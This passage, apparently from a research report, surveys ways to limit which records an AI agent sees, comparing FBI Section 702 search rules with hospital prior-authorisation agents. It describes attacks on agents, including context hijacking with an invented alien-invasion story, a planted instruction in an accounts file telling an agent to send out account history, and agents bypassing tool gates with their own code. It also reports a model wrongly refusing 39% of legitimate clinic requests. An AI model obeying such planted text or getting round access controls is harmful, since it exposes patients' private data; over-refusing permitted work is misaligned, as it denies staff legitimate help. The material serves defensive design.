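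The evidence that the rules deter useful searches is weak. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard colleagues were. Nobody has analysed why the number of searches fell or identified a threat that the FBI missed because of the fall, though searches that nobody made would leave little trace. Since June 2023, at least one medium-sized field office has gone beyond the rules by requiring written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those about foreigners. Staff there said that the lawyers could manage the work and that analysts liked having a record to protect them.

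Some of the burden comes from duplicated reviews. The inspector general recommends that the National Security Division continue to review every search about a US person, while the FBI's short-staffed audit office concentrates on what the division does not cover. Just Security proposes letting judges decide whether to allow a search. If an analyst's reasons were too weak, the court would refuse the warrant, and she would have no reason to fear discipline for asking.

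An AI agent would not avoid a search for fear of punishment. It would still have to wait for a lawyer, and someone would have to pay for the lawyer's time.

### Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by 4 December. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's current approval expires, and companies must still hand over data until then. The Brennan Center calculates the expiry date as 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that the court's yearly approval covers the agencies' procedures for collecting, handling and searching data but does not extend the law itself.

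The heads of ODNI, DOJ and the CIA asked Congress in November to restore Section 702 and warned that delay would endanger lives. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want to require a court order before anyone searches for an American's private messages. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702.

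RISAA's requirement to audit every search about a US person was temporary and ended no later than 20 April 2026. DOJ can continue the audits voluntarily, but they would be mandatory again only if a renewal restored the requirement.

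## Deciding which information an agent's task needs

Context scoping requires a stricter test than the FBI's query standard, because a person or system has to choose which items enter the agent's context.

A set of items is sufficient if the agent can complete the task correctly with nothing else from the record. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Zhang and colleagues test need one item at a time and exclude anything that is useful only for confirmation or extra context. In one of their tasks, the user asks for a scholarship report that contains everything the committee needs, so a spreadsheet with further personal details is out of scope.

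### Interchangeable items and later lookups

Testing one item at a time can give the wrong answer when two items meet the same need. Suppose an insurer's form for a diabetes drug accepts either a high fasting glucose or a high HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over several months, and the patient's record contains both. The agent can do without either value as long as it has the other, so testing them separately would show that neither is necessary. But if the hospital withholds both, the request fails.

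When either of two items would be enough for a task, neither is strictly necessary, even though the task needs one of them. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) illustrates this problem with a doctor who must send a record to one of two specialists. The paper replaces necessity with non-redundancy, which tests whether the plan would still work if this step were removed and the rest stayed the same. The hospital could apply this test to the lab values by removing one item at a time, checking that the rest is still sufficient before considering the next. If it starts with the most sensitive items, it will tend to keep the less sensitive of two alternatives.

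A task can have several minimal sets of information, and the one with the fewest items may not be the least sensitive. Four physiotherapy notes may reveal less than one HIV test result. To handle these alternatives, Zhang and colleagues record the acceptable paths through a task and fix the scope before any model runs. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that permission for one path may not cover another, so an agent can complete its task and still exceed its authority.

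The other difficulty is that what the agent needs next may depend on what it has just read. In another example from Tschantz and colleagues, a doctor can make a diagnosis from an X-ray 90% of the time, and otherwise has to send the record to an outside practice for a further test. Nobody can tell before the X-ray which patients will need the transfer, so a rule set in advance must either allow it for every patient or block it even for the 10% who need it.

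The outside test also fails to produce a diagnosis 20% of the time. Sending the record was still reasonable in those cases, given what the doctor knew. An agent's need for an item should therefore be judged by what the agent had read when it asked, not by whether the item turned out to help.

### Fixed lists for each type of task

A hospital can list in advance which fields an agent is permitted to access for each type of task. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the workflow's owner set this scope together with a data steward, privacy reviewer or subject expert, and that the agent have no part in it.

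*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses such lists to limit what an agent sends to outside tools. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, and the agent sends a weather service the full name and address of a cancer centre. According to its list, the service needs only a city, so the software replaces the address with "New York, NY". Across 307 tool calls by three models from 2024, this kind of rewriting cut a weighted measure of unnecessary sensitive data by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call remained valid. With only an instruction to protect privacy, the same models had included unnecessary sensitive data in 36% to 76% of calls.

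If a tool has no list, the software treats only the tool's required fields as necessary. This worked nearly as well on 25 real tool descriptions, with a 79% reduction. A tool's operator could defeat the method by marking every field as necessary, so the software flags tools marked this way.

Lists suit a weather service, which needs the same information every time, better than they suit patient records. If the list for the diabetes drug includes both lab values, the agent gets one more than it needs. If it includes only HbA1c, the agent has no lab value for a patient who has had only a glucose test. Someone also has to write a list for every task, and Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AirGapAgent* that this becomes unmanageable as the number of tasks and types of data grows.

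### Purposes attached to data

Another approach is to label the data with the purposes it may serve. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, proposed building these labels into the database. Their example is an online bookseller that collects a customer's name, address, email and card details for a purchase. One table lists who outside the company may receive each item for that purpose and how long the company may keep it. Another lists which programs may read each item. The shipping program can read the address but not the card number, and the program that charges the card cannot see which books the customer bought.

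The design assumes that each purpose always needs the same items. Agrawal and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using the example of Bob, a customer who accepts telemarketing calls at home but not at work. If the database records only that Bob agreed to telemarketing, a query can obtain his work number. The company can split the purpose in two, or it can store separate permissions for every user and item, which makes queries slower.

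Later work on purpose-based access control arranged purposes in hierarchies, so that "payment" could include "prior authorisation". *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Byun and Li. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such systems attach allowed and prohibited purposes to data, assign roles under certain conditions, and modify queries to fit. When a request declares a purpose, the system returns the data whose labels match it.

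Tschantz and colleagues object that this method doesn't specify which purposes belong to which roles, or stop someone who has obtained data for one purpose from using it for another. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) identifies a more basic weakness in most systems, which treat a purpose as a name with no defined meaning.

The back-scan agent's purpose is payment, which also covers requests for HIV drugs, so the labels let the agent see every back-pain patient's HIV result, as the broad hospital role did. The hospital could define a narrower purpose, "approval of spinal scans", but that would amount to writing a fixed list.

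Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish what a requester may access from the least information the request needs, and design a system to determine both. It first filters a person's data by the requester's relationship to them and purpose, then reduces the result to the smallest connected set of facts that answers the question. The requester gets a text answer with references to its sources, and gets the original documents only if the person approves. The authors sketch this protocol and illustrate it with medical and legal cases. Reducing the data is still the hard part, because the software must determine when a set of facts is enough to answer the question.

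### Purposes inferred from a plan

Tschantz and colleagues propose that an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a reward that measures how well an action serves the purpose. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

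In the X-ray example, a diagnosis is worth 12. If the X-ray is clear and the doctor diagnoses at once, the plan is worth 12γ, or 10.8 when γ is 0.9. Sending the record to the outside practice first delays the diagnosis by a step and lowers the plan's value to 12γ², or 9.72. A doctor planning only for treatment would not send the record in this case, so the transfer was not for treatment. If the X-ray is unclear, the best plan includes the transfer.

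The method uses a model of the situation to check whether a record of someone's actions fits a best plan for the permitted purpose. It handles interchangeable items, since a plan can include either specialist, and later lookups, since a plan can branch on what the X-ray shows. However, someone has to build the model, with its probabilities and rewards, for each kind of task. People also don't always find the best plan, so honest mistakes can look like violations.

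Actions can also fit more than one purpose. In the example, the doctor owns the outside practice and profits from each referral. When the X-ray is unclear, a doctor who wants a diagnosis and one who wants the fee would do the same thing, so no analysis of their actions could tell them apart.

### A separate model that selects the data

A language model can read a task description and choose the relevant data without anyone writing a list or building a model of the task. Bagdasarian and colleagues tried this in 2024 to protect personal assistants from what they call context hijacking, in which an outsider talking to the assistant invents a situation that makes sharing private data seem reasonable. In one example, a restaurant's booking system tells the assistant that aliens have invaded and that it must reveal the user's age to save the Earth.

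AirGapAgent uses two models. One, the minimiser, receives the user's task and data and picks the items the task needs. The other talks to an outsider and has only those items. The minimiser never sees the outsider's messages, so nothing the outsider says can change its choice. If the outsider has a legitimate reason to ask for more, the user can approve the extra item.

The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people with 26 items of data each. The tasks ranged from making a restaurant booking to answering a doctor's questions. The table gives the results for the easier items and tasks.

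| Model | Private data protected under attack: one agent | The same: AirGapAgent | Needed data shared without attack: one agent | The same: AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

The minimiser protected a large share of private data with every model, though the share of needed data it let through fell by between about one and ten percentage points. It depended heavily on a specific task description. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", the average share of private data protected fell from 97% to 69%.

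The scores also measure agreement with another model. Gemini Ultra labelled what was appropriate to share, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They acknowledge that Gemini Ultra's own high score as a minimiser is therefore unsurprising. One label allowed sharing a job applicant's holiday preferences in an interview because the employer might need to plan shifts.

AirGapAgent chooses the data before the conversation starts, so it cannot include data that turns out to be needed only later. It asks the user for that data instead, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) warns that frequent permission requests cause fatigue. The minimiser also needs access to all the data to choose from it, which moves the exposure to a better-protected model but doesn't remove it.

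Several later systems kept the separate model but had it write rules. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a model writes a policy for each task from trusted information, and ordinary software checks every proposed action against it. Zheng and colleagues have a model draft short-lived permissions that a fixed program validates. Such checks are consistent, but they are only as good as the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the design in *Contextual Agent Security* assumes the model writing the policy is safe.

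Newer selectors still tend to keep too much. *Minim* (2026) tests models that decide which items on a computer screen an agent should receive. A model trained for the job kept about 12% of the items, while general models following instructions kept 26% to 35%, including sensitive material irrelevant to the task. Larger models did not reliably do better.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests role lists, here based on department, with and without a small model that predicts which permissions each task needs. The test used invented office tasks from six departments, each with a correct set drawn from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Compared with granting every permission, the department lists alone reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding the model increased the reduction to 84.4%.

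The second figure counts needed permissions that the model removed by mistake. At the recommended settings, 21% of tasks lost at least one. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for use should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No tested setting met both conditions. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions less often but granted unneeded ones more often.

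### Privacy Conductor

In *Privacy Conductor*, by Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), people write the access policy, a fixed program enforces it, and the agent receives only documents that its user may already see. The researchers also test whether a language model could take over labelling the documents.

Each label contains a sensitivity tier, such as "financial" or "clinical sensitive", and a list of the roles that may receive the document. The program checks that the requester has a valid role in the current setting and that the role is on the list. For a document about an individual, it also checks that someone has assigned the requester to that person. It refuses access if any check fails. It never reads the wording of the request, so clever phrasing has no effect.

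The researchers built an imaginary clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 pairs of requester and document. When people wrote the labels, the program allowed 259 pairs and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. The researchers then had six models label the same documents, running one model both with and without extended reasoning. The models received the tiers, the roles and general guidance, such as restricting HIV records to doctors. Each labelled every document five times.

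| Model | Tier matches | Access list matches | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
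| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were much more consistent on tiers than on access lists, and every wrongful release came from an error in an access list. A document's type largely indicates its tier (a lab report, for example, is nearly always clinical), but the document's contents don't show whether this clinic lets nurses read it. Taking a majority vote over the five runs did not solve the problem. For Sonnet 5, majority voting led to 66 wrongly released documents, more than in any single run.

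A model can have a low match rate without releasing too much information. GPT-5.4 matched the fewest access lists but also wrongly released the fewest documents, because it refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests (39%). That many refusals would make it unusable in a clinic.

The models were at somewhat of a disadvantage in this comparison because they were not given the clinic's actual policy. A new employee with the same page of guidance might also have written different access lists. The researchers concede that, with one person's labels as the standard, they cannot separate model error from ordinary human disagreement. The changes between runs are harder to excuse because they don't depend on that standard. A hospital that had Opus 4.8 label its documents once would enforce whichever set of labels it happened to get. Some of the variation may come from random sampling, which the researchers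 could not switch off for every model.

They also asked the models to judge 214 disclosures from real HIPAA cases, without the program. GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, agreeing with the court-based answer 87.8% of the time. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it permitted 11 of those. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they show how a high overall score can hide poor performance on the disclosures that matter most.

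Privacy Conductor mainly determines what a user is authorised to see. The assignment check keeps doctors out of the files of other doctors' patients, and the researchers describe it as establishing need-to-know. But the program does not use the request, so it gives the same answer whatever the task. It also releases or withholds whole documents, so it cannot release the painkillers from a medicines list and withhold the HIV drugs. A hospital would still need another method to choose among the documents the agent may see.

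### Two methods for the back scan

Suppose the hospital tries both a fixed list and a separate model for its back-scan requests. The list includes the patient's identity and insurance number, notes on the back complaint, earlier spinal images, painkillers and steroids. The model receives a description of the task and selects the relevant information from the record.

The table shows the likely results for the two patients from earlier sections. The last column adds a conditional list. Under this list, the agent reads the back complaint first and may open HIV results only if the pain has lasted less than six weeks and the patient has a warning sign such as fever.

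| Patient | Fixed list | Model told only "request a lumbar MRI" | Model told the symptoms and treatment | Conditional list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of physiotherapy without relief | Enough, and no HIV result | Probably enough, perhaps with extra items | Enough, probably no HIV result | Enough, and no HIV result |
| Three weeks of pain, with fever | HIV result missing | HIV result probably missing | HIV result probably included | HIV result included |

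The model does better than the plain list only when it has a good description, and most of the details in that description come from the patient's record. The doctor's order could supply those details, or another model could read the notes and summarize them.

The conditional list works for both patients because people have already written down the medical rules for these scans. The model only has to report how long the pain has lasted and whether there is a fever. These are questions about what a document contains, which the models in Thornton and colleagues' test handled better than questions about who should receive it. The list would still be wrong for a patient who stopped physiotherapy because of depression, unless someone had added a rule for psychiatric notes.

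### Model judgement and written rules

One reason to let a capable model judge what information a task needs is the sheer variety of tasks. A hospital can write good rules for back scans because it handles many of them, but an assistant that answers whatever a doctor asks may never see the same task twice. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* argues that policies people maintain by hand soon become inadequate because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts. People who write rules also tend to allow too much access, as hospital roles show, and Noyan's results suggest how much judging each task separately can reduce exposure. Models may get better at this judgement, although *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that even the leading models of the time had trouble predicting the least a prompt must disclose.

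One reason for written rules is consistency. If two patients have the same symptoms, their HIV results should be handled the same way, and a person should be able to explain and correct the rule. Thornton and colleagues found that some models mostly added roles to access lists while another mostly left them out, so if a hospital relies on a model's judgement, its privacy policy depends on which supplier it chooses.

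The other reason for written rules would remain even with a better model, because completing a task correctly is often a matter of degree. Suppose the physiotherapy notes give the back-scan request an 80% chance of approval, and the psychiatric notes would raise it to 90%. A model that plans only for approval would read the psychiatric notes, because Tschantz and colleagues' reward counts any improvement and subtracts nothing for lost privacy. The patient or an accountable member of staff should decide whether ten percentage points justify opening those notes, because that is a value judgement and neither the record nor the insurer's form contains the answer.

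These arguments are compatible because staff can set the outer limit and decide how to treat sensitive items, while a model chooses within that limit for each task. Noyan's design grants a permission only if both the department's list and the model allow it, so a mistaken or manipulated model cannot give the agent more than the list permits. The model can still withhold something the task needs, and at Noyan's error rate a clerk would have to step in for about one request in five.

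## Enforcing the limit before information reaches the agent

Once a hospital has decided what information a back-scan request needs, its software has to limit the agent to that information. The harder of the two cases is the patient who has had back pain for three weeks and now has a fever. A clerk in the prior authorisation office asks the agent to request approval for her scan. The hospital has several chances to keep unneeded information out of the agent's context before the letter is finished, and each can fail in a different way.

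### Whose permissions the agent uses

The agent needs permission to open records, and the simplest arrangement is to give it the same access as the clerk who uses it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files, works this way. According to a UK government report on a trial of Copilot, the assistant adopts its user's permissions and retrieves only documents the user could normally open.

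Running an agent with the permissions of the person using it is safer than giving every agent the same powerful account. With a shared account, a clerk who isn't allowed to open psychiatric notes could ask the agent to open them for her, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The log would also show the account's name instead of hers.

But an agent that uses a person's permissions also gets any access that person was given by mistake. The Australian government gave Copilot to more than 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*. The official evaluation, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, found that Copilot had let some of them open documents they should not have had permission to see, and had brought up sensitive data that staff had not classified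 or stored properly. One agency's representative blamed poor management of SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, rather than Copilot.

It is fair to blame old permission mistakes for exposing private files, but Copilot made those mistakes matter more. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* quotes a press report that some companies had chosen "allow all" for their personnel software because selecting individual users was too much trouble. This did little harm while ordinary employees had no tool for finding the files. Once they had Copilot, some could read an executive's inbox.

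Correcting the permissions would solve that problem, but the agent could still see more than its task requires. The clerk can open HIV results because she handles requests for HIV drugs, so the agent, which has the same access, can open every back-pain patient's HIV result. Microsoft's guide to securing Copilot lists access beyond what users need for their role as a risk. But even access limited to the clerk's role would be too broad here, because her role covers many tasks and the agent is doing one.

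### A credential for one task

The hospital can narrow the agent's authority by combining several limits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's authority as only what every party in the chain of delegation may do under permissions that have not expired. For the back scan, the agent may open a document only if the clerk and the agent service may both open it and the hospital's template for spinal scans includes it. The agent therefore cannot open HIV drug records, even though the clerk can, because the template leaves them out.

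Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, sets an agent's access limits before the agent starts and gives it no way to negotiate them. Software then issues a credential, a digital pass that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The credential expires no later than the task does, after ten minutes in Silverlock's example. It works only with a key that the model never receives, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless on its own.

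A failure at this step usually involves a credential that grants too much access or lasts too long. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 keys to outside services in one agent's settings file. On another agent's machine, any program could read all of that agent's credentials. The company's solution was a separate program that holds the keys and makes calls for the agent.

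The limit is harder to enforce when an agent serves several people at once. If a doctor and a billing clerk share an agent in a group chat, it may answer the clerk from notes that only the doctor can open. The hospital can run a separate agent for each person, or restrict the shared agent to information both may see, which makes it less useful. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution.

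### Filtering before and after the search

The agent now looks for evidence about the patient's back. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. They then return the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The system can apply permissions before, during or after this search.

Filtering after the search means finding the ten nearest passages in the whole collection and discarding those the agent is not allowed to read. Suppose the agent is allowed to read 15% of the collection, and permission is unrelated to relevance. On average, 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 results remain. The chance that none remain is 0.85¹⁰, so in about one search in five the agent receives nothing, however many relevant passages it is allowed to read. It may then report that the patient has no physiotherapy notes.

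The system could fetch more results to make up for the losses, but it would need 67 to end up with ten on average, and 100 for a 94% chance of at least ten. The odds are much worse in a real hospital, where thousands of other patients have notes about back pain that closely resemble this patient's. A search of every record would return mostly other patients' notes.

Filtering first avoids this. The system collects the permitted passages and compares each one with the query, so it misses nothing. The computation grows with the number of permitted passages, and *Compass* (2025), a study of filtered search, describes the method as impractical beyond a few thousand. One patient's record will often be smaller than that. The hospital can therefore select the record by patient number, remove the document types outside the template and compare the query with every remaining passage.

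An agent that searches millions of intelligence reports needs an index. A common kind links each item to similar ones, and the search follows the links towards the query. *RACORN* (Kim and Choe, 2026) compares two ways of applying permissions during the search. ACORN-1 considers only permitted items as it moves. HNSW, the standard method, passes through any item but returns only permitted ones. The table shows results for 100 million items derived from images, with permissions assigned at random. "Found" is the share of the 100 nearest permitted items that the search returned.

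| Share of items permitted | ACORN-1: found | ACORN-1: time | HNSW: found | HNSW: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67% | 6 ms | 95% | 39 ms |
| 1% | 40% | 6 ms | 97% | 101 ms |
| 0.5% | 17% | 6 ms | 98% | 185 ms |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1 ms | 99% | 755 ms |

ACORN-1 stops early when it runs out of permitted neighbours, so its fastest searches miss the most items. An agent that received such a result would have no sign that anything was missing. Kim and Choe's own method passes through forbidden items to reach permitted ones but never returns them, so the search software handles forbidden items but the model never receives them. It found at least 95% of the right items when 3% or fewer of all items were permitted. When 1% were permitted and both methods were set to find 90% of the right items, it was between 1.3 and 8.4 times as fast as HNSW.

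Existing products differ in how they filter. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan et al., 2026) tested three of them, including pgvector and Milvus, on film descriptions and reviews. pgvector often searched first and filtered afterwards, even when an exact search of the permitted items would have been about as fast and missed nothing. Milvus switches to an exact search, which typically takes one to five milliseconds, when a filter excludes more than 93% of the items. In the 15% example the filter excludes only 85%, so Milvus would keep using its index. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (Lu et al., 2026) found that methods which filter first do better than methods which search first when few items are permitted, but worse when many are.

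A hospital could also build a separate index for each role, so that doctors search clinical notes and administrators search billing records. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) calculate in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that complete separation would mean storing between 5 and 15 times as many items in their test collections, because items shared between roles would be copied into each role's index. Their compromise duplicates only some groups of items. With about 10% extra storage, it answered roughly 2,000 queries a second on a million items, compared with 24 for a single index whose results were filtered after the search. The access rules came from a benchmark, not a working organisation.

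This approach suits roles better than tasks, because roles are few and fairly stable. Kim and Choe also point out that an index with access rights built into it goes out of date when those rights change. If the hospital withdraws a clerk's access to psychiatric notes and doesn't update the index, her agent may still find them. A system that checks current permissions at each search avoids this.

A filter can also miss part of the store. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was processing emails labelled confidential, despite a rule their organisations had set to prevent it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault to a coding error that let items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders past the rule. Microsoft responded that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to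 see" (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This was probably true, since the users had written the emails themselves, but the rule was meant to limit what the assistant processed, regardless of what the users were authorised to see.

### Returning fields instead of documents

After filtering, the agent is still allowed to see the patient's whole medicines list, but the request needs only the painkillers and steroids on it. The hospital can replace the tool that opens the whole list with one that returns only those drugs, with their dates and doses.

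This works for data that the record system already stores in separate fields. But a physiotherapist's note is free text, and it may mention that the patient missed a session because of an appointment at an HIV clinic. If the tool returns the note, the agent receives that detail too. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate component redact or summarise such text before release. It is a position paper and does not test the proposal. If the component missed the mention of the clinic, the note would still look properly redacted, so nobody would have a reason to check it.

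### How the gate works

The model proposes a tool call as text, so the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent's tools, can check the call with a pre-execution gate before running it. The gate compares the tool's name and arguments, such as the patient number, document type and date range, with the task's limits. It blocks any call they don't explicitly allow. If the agent mistypes a digit in the patient number, the gate blocks the call before another patient's record enters the context.

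The gate needs to check a tool call's arguments as well as the tool. A gate that approves "read laboratory results" without checking which results would let the HIV test through with the blood count. Silverlock adds that the harness must finalize the complete request before the check and then run exactly that request, so that nothing can change in between.

Tallam lists six things a gate can do besides allow or refuse a request: pause, ask a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the request, defer it until a condition holds, and undo an action. For example, if the agent asked for all laboratory results since 2015, the gate could change the request to blood counts from the past month.

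These checks take very little time. Tallam's test implementation made each decision in under ten microseconds, though it ran without a live agent. Maiti puts the wait for a model's response at between half a second and three seconds, so the delay from a check is noticeable only if a person or another model has to make the decision.

The gate also has to be placed where it can detect what the agent is doing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A gate that receives only the screen position of a click cannot distinguish opening an X-ray from opening an HIV result. One solution the paper describes is to check the messages between the browser and the website, which identify what the browser is requesting.

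An agent may also be able to bypass the gate, as FBI analysts could with the filter that nobody counted as a search. If it can write and run programs, it might use one to contact a database directly. Silverlock therefore adds network limits, and Maiti's company lets each agent connect only to listed destinations. A mistake in the harness then doesn't automatically let the agent connect to everything else.

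### Why instructions are weaker

A much easier approach is to write "do not open psychiatric notes" in the agent's instructions. The models that Li and Xu tested often sent out sensitive data that wasn't needed, even when instructed to protect privacy. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but an instruction would still be weaker protection.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a language model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, and that nobody can prove it will always apply a rule. If it refuses correctly 99% of the time, someone who finds the wording that produces the other 1% can use it repeatedly. Silverlock argues that a limit is not a boundary if people can talk their way past it. Even without an attacker, if each of 100 requests had an independent 1% chance of getting past the rule, the chance of at least one doing so would be about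 63%. The text that the agent reads can also change its behaviour, and in a hospital much of that text comes from outside.

The instruction is still worth including, since an agent that knows its limits will probably make fewer calls that the gate refuses. One weakness of the gate is that it enforces a mistaken template as strictly as a correct one. If the hospital forgot to exclude psychiatric notes, the gate would allow every request for them, even though a model might sensibly avoid opening them.

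### Asking for more

The agent has now read the notes about the patient's back pain and found that the pain began three weeks ago and that she has a fever. It also knows that the record contains an HIV test, because it started with a list of document types and dates. It proposes a tool call to open the test result, giving the fever and the three weeks of pain as its reasons.

The hospital's conditional list allows this, provided the reasons are true. The gate should check those reasons against the dates and temperature in the record, which the agent cannot edit, rather than rely on the agent's account.

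No written rule will cover every case. If another patient gave up physiotherapy because of depression, the agent may need a psychiatric note that the list excludes. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* describes a data filter that withholds such an item and can have the agent ask the user for an explicit justification. In the back scan example, the clerk would decide whether the agent gets the note.

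Silverlock sets a stricter rule, under which a person can release a sensitive item only if the task's original limits allowed for that possibility. Releasing anything else requires a new task with a new agent. This prevents an agent from collecting exceptions until the limits no longer restrict it, but the new agent has to repeat some of the work. Silverlock also warns that people who receive constant requests soon approve them without reading, as many Windows users did when asked to confirm routine actions. The log would still make the control appear to be working.

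### Restricting where information goes next

The agent may now read the HIV result, but it should enter the result only on the insurer's form. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data can go after a program has read it.

Silverlock's version applies to the whole task. When the agent requests the HIV result, the harness withholds it until the agent has lost access to web search, email and anything else that could carry the result elsewhere, and every checkpoint has confirmed the change. The agent can still submit the insurer's form, but it cannot regain the other tools during that task. Tallam notes that ordinary policy software evaluates each request separately, so it has no natural way to apply a rule that depends on what the agent has already read.

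In Silverlock's worked example, an agent compares a payment company's report with a firm's accounts. The accounts contain a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent could contact support when the task began, but it lost that ability before it read the report, so the attempt fails even if the model follows the instruction.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer-grained method that tracks each item of data. The agent writes a short program instead of calling tools directly, and the program receives sensitive data inside a sealed container. The program can compute on the contents only with functions that cannot write to a file, use the network or otherwise affect anything outside, and the result stays sealed. A compiler checks the program before it runs and rejects it if it breaks these rules.

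Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares confidential contracts. The agent can have a program find the differences and pass them to a separate model, with no tools or memory, for a summary. The agent's own model never reads the contracts. They report no significant loss in task performance. A hospital could use the same method to place the HIV result in the insurer's form without adding it to the agent's context. The agent then couldn't use the result to decide what to do next, so the hospital would need ordinary software to make that decision.

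Both methods depend on narrow outputs. Silverlock's accounting agent can post only a status and some totals, with no free text. A letter to an insurer arguing for a scan needs free text, which could mention the patient's HIV status even if the insurer didn't need to know it.

### Logging and ending the task

The gate and the harness should write the log, because the model's own account of what it did may be wrong. Silverlock's log records the task, the person behind it, what the agent requested, what it was allowed to have and whether the call succeeded. It also includes refused requests, which the FBI did not record for its sensitive searches. The log should normally identify documents without copying their contents, because copying them would create another store of HIV results. The log will be incomplete if any tool runs outside the harness.

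When the insurer accepts the request, the credential expires and the hospital deletes the agent's context. This safeguard usually fails because a note the agent saved remains after the credential expires. If the agent saved "HIV test negative, fever" to its memory, another agent might read it next month during a request for a different scan. The hospital therefore has to filter what an agent writes to memory as well as what it reads.

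Once the task ends, a new agent must start again from the record if the insurer asks a question two days later. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty when a user makes a second request. Clearing the context is secure but discards useful work, and keeping it means setting new permissions while it still contains untrusted text.

### Human counterparts

Most of these controls resemble one that hospitals or intelligence agencies already use on people.

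| Control on the agent | Human counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task template | Hospital role | A role covers months of varied work, while a template covers one type of task |
| Filter on the store | Compartment | A compartment's list changes rarely, while the filter can change with every patient |
| Pre-execution gate | FBI query standard | A lawyer can judge whether an analyst's facts are convincing, while a gate can only apply a written rule |
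| Request for more | Emergency override | A nurse approves her own access and answers for it later, while someone else must approve the agent's |
| List of documents without their contents | Discovery under Directive 501 | Officials make a few requests, while an agent can make hundreds |
| Information-flow control | Originator control | A marking tells the reader to ask before sharing, while software can block the transfer |

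The hospital can also remove a patient's record from an agent entirely by deleting the agent's context and notes, although copies may survive in other systems. An agency that withdraws an analyst's access lacks this advantage, because the analyst remembers what she read.

### Standards for agents in late 2026

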